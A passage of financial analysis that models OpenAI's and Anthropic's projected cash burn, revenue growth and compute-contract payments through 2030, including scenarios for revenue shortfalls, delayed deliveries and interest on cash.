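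Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 from the July total leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. If that total still holds, the burn has to rise after its brief dip in 2027.

The total may now be too low, because OpenAI expects to burn about $20 billion more in 2026 than it had forecast. If the July projection used the earlier forecast and the other years haven't changed, the total is now about $298 billion, and most of the improvement since May is gone. But OpenAI may instead be spending money in 2026 that it had planned to spend later, which would leave the total unchanged.

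The July projection puts revenue at $350 billion in 2030, higher than the $280 billion target reported earlier in the year. Revenue would have to grow from $105 billion in 2027 by about 49% a year to reach that level. At that steady rate, it would be about $157 billion in 2028 and $234 billion in 2029, for a total of about $846 billion from 2027 through 2030.

If revenue came in 10% below that path in each of the four years and spending didn't change, OpenAI would burn another $85 billion in cash, raising its five-year total by 30%. If it cut spending by 30 cents for each dollar of missing revenue, the extra burn would be about $59 billion.

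A delay would be worse. Suppose revenue stayed at $35 billion in 2027 and then followed the same path a year late, reaching $234 billion in 2030. By the end of 2030, OpenAI's total revenue would be about $315 billion lower, and it would have burned about $590 billion with no savings or about $500 billion with them. It would have to raise four to five times what it raised in its record March round. It is hard to imagine investors putting up that much for a company that had just missed its forecast by $70 billion in one year, so OpenAI would have to renegotiate or cut its orders long before 2030.

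These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's projection covers all its planned spending, including compute it hasn't ordered, while the Anthropic scenarios count only signed contracts.

A fairer comparison would use the payment schedule for OpenAI's contracts, which OpenAI hasn't published. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes the $750 billion as running through 2030, but some of it must come later because the Amazon contract lasts until about 2034. If two thirds of it, $500 billion, fell due from 2027 to 2030, payments would average $125 billion a year. To keep compute at 60% of revenue, OpenAI would need average revenue of $208 billion a year, more than four times its November run rate. On the same basis, Anthropic needs 2.4 times its October run rate, and it has more than twice as much cash as OpenAI.

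### Late deliveries, spending cuts and interest

The scenarios assume that suppliers deliver on time, but late data centres would postpone some of the payments. If a quarter of the compute that Anthropic expects to pay for after September 2027 arrived a year late, about $29 billion of payments would move past the end of 2030. Tunguz estimates that OpenAI will pay Oracle $25 billion in 2027. If half of that slipped into 2028, OpenAI would burn $12.5 billion less cash in 2027. Delays would help a company with too few customers, but a company short of chips would lose sales as well as paying later.

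The scenarios leave out the interest each company would earn on its cash. At 4% a year, Anthropic's $249 billion would earn about $10 billion in the first year, enough to cover nearly half of its other cash costs if sales were flat. OpenAI's $107 billion would earn about $4 billion, and less as the money ran down.

Neither company would keep spending as planned while its cash ran out. Anthropic could stop ordering new capacity, which would keep it close to the signed-contracts scenario. OpenAI has a bigger gap between its plans and its contracts. Its July projection for compute and infrastructure spending up to 2030 is about $106 billion above the reported total of its signed contracts, and the gap is larger than that because some of those contracts run past 2030. OpenAI could cut this uncontracted spending by not signing new contracts, without asking suppliers for concessions.
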